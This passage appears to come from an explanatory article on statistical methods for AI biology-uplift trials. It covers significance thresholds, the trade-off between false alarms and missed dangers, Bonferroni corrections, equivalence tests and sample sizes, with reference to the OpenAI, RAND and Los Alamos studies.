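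- The effects of AI on different tasks vary around a common average. If the models' wrong DNA sequences really did hold people back in DNA assembly, the pooled estimate would partly hide a real problem by treating it as bad luck.
- The next task resembles these five, one of which was a warm-up in measuring liquids. Five tasks also say little about how much AI's effect varies from task to task, so the prior has more influence on the interval than it would with 50.
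- The model deals adequately with links between tasks. It allows for some people being more able than others, but a lead in cell culture could also carry over into virus production.

The researchers tried three other versions of the model and got broadly similar pooled estimates, although estimates for individual tasks differed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* says in one place that the upper limit "likely" rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold, and in another that it excludes them. "Likely" is more accurate, because a larger effect still has about a 2.5% probability under the model. A modest benefit is the best single interpretation of the trial, but a doubling of success and a small decrease both remain possible.

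### False alarms and missed dangers

Every threshold for significance trades one kind of mistake against another. A strict threshold reduces false alarms, in which a trial seems to show uplift that doesn't exist, but it increases the number of real effects that go unnoticed. The table shows the trade-off for a one-sided test with 25 people per group, as in each of OpenAI's cohorts:

| Significance threshold | Chance of a false alarm if AI has no effect | Chance of missing a true effect of 0.7 standard deviations |
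|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 57% |
| 0.001 (Bonferroni, 50 tests) | 0.1% | 77% |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, because the field is young, researchers have many choices about how to analyse their data, and an early false positive could set a bad precedent. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for very large registered trials. They also recommend describing results as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting them into significant and non-significant.

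OpenAI argues that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but that a false negative may be much more harmful in a test for dangerous abilities. It wanted its study to act as a tripwire, which would be of little use if it rarely went off. This is hard to reconcile with its use of the Bonferroni correction. Assuming 50 tests, the correction would have made the trial miss an effect of 0.7 about three times out of four.

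Suppose a company runs a trial of this size for each of 1,000 models, of which 100 produce an uplift of 0.7 standard deviations and 900 produce none. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the trials would produce 45 false alarms and miss 21 of the 100 dangerous models. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 would avoid about 40 false alarms but add 36 misses, which is worthwhile only if unnecessary safeguards are nearly as bad as an undetected danger. Raising it to 0.20 would avoid 16 of the 21 misses but add 135 false alarms, which makes sense if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

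OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger for deciding whether to add safeguards, but the stricter standard is easier to defend when announcing that AI causes uplift, because other researchers and lawmakers will build on that claim. A company can treat suggestive evidence as enough to justify precautions but not a scientific conclusion. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards even though the measured uplift was below its limit.

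Under the guidelines, trials would also be larger, which would reduce both kinds of mistake. The guidelines recommend planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better information. Detecting effects of that size with 80% power at a two-sided threshold of 0.005 would take roughly 170 to 300 people per group, about 70% more than at 0.05. OpenAI's study and the laboratory trial both had far fewer people per group.

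*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, rejects formal hypothesis testing for these trials. It argues that participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for a single yes-or-no test to mean much. It recommends that researchers instead record what happens at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and treat observations of how people use the AI as a main result. In the pilot, watching participants revealed that the AI described red buttons that did not exist on laboratory machines, which a p-value would not have shown.

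The paper suggests a rule of thumb for choosing a sample size, based on how easily an attacker gives up. Someone with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would make about 100 attempts on average, so even a success rate of 1 in 100 matters. The paper therefore recommends at least 100 people in the AI group. But if each person has a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

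Rich description can help show how AI helps or misleads people, but it can't replace a comparison. In the pilot, three of five people with AI and one of five without it succeeded on the first attempt. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −16 to +73 percentage points, and detailed notes on ten people can't show whether the more successful novices did better because of AI or luck. The paper also says that regulators and designers don't currently need a single unambiguous answer, but companies have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and that is harder with only a description and no estimate of the effect.

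### Showing that uplift is too small to matter

Marcus points out that researchers can't prove a null hypothesis, only fail to reject it. A trial can't show that AI's effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is probably smaller than some amount, which is usually what people want to know. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering an equivalence test when researchers expect little or no effect.

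An ordinary test starts by assuming no effect and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test starts by assuming that there is a meaningful effect, so the researchers have to provide evidence that there isn't:

1. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the smallest uplift that would matter.
2. After it, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the uplift. This leaves a 5% chance of error at the upper end.
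3. If the whole interval lies below the margin, they can conclude that there was no meaningful uplift. If it includes the margin, the trial hasn't settled the question.

A full equivalence test also checks that AI did not make people perform meaningfully worse, but only the upper limit matters for safety. The same result can pass both a test for a difference and a test for equivalence. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4 points and the margin is 0.5, AI has a real effect that is too small to matter.

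RAND's 90% interval has an upper limit of about +0.6, so its data would have supported a claim of no meaningful uplift from those two models under those conditions if the margin had been one point, but not if it had been half a point. Mouton and colleagues set no margin in advance, and choosing one now that the result is known would prove little. Still, describing the uplift as "probably less than one point" is more useful than reporting "no significant difference".

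The laboratory trial would pass or fail depending on whether the margin was an absolute difference or a ratio. Its result for the core sequence rules out a gain of 10 percentage points but not a doubling. Researchers therefore have to choose both the type of margin and its size in advance.

Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a chosen margin, need large samples. If AI has no effect, ruling out an uplift of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 140 people per group. If AI has a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations, it takes about 550 per group. With the 25 people per group in OpenAI's study, the test would have had 80% power only if the margin were at least 0.7 standard deviations, even if the model had no effect.

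A badly run equivalence test can also wrongly suggest that AI makes no meaningful difference, because AI refusals, bored participants and controls who secretly use chatbots all push the measured difference toward zero. One safeguard is a third group that gets help almost certain to work, such as an hour a day with an experienced biologist. If the tutored group clearly outperforms the internet-only group and the AI group does not, the trial could detect useful help. If the tutored group does no better either, the null result for AI provides very little evidence that AI doesn't help.
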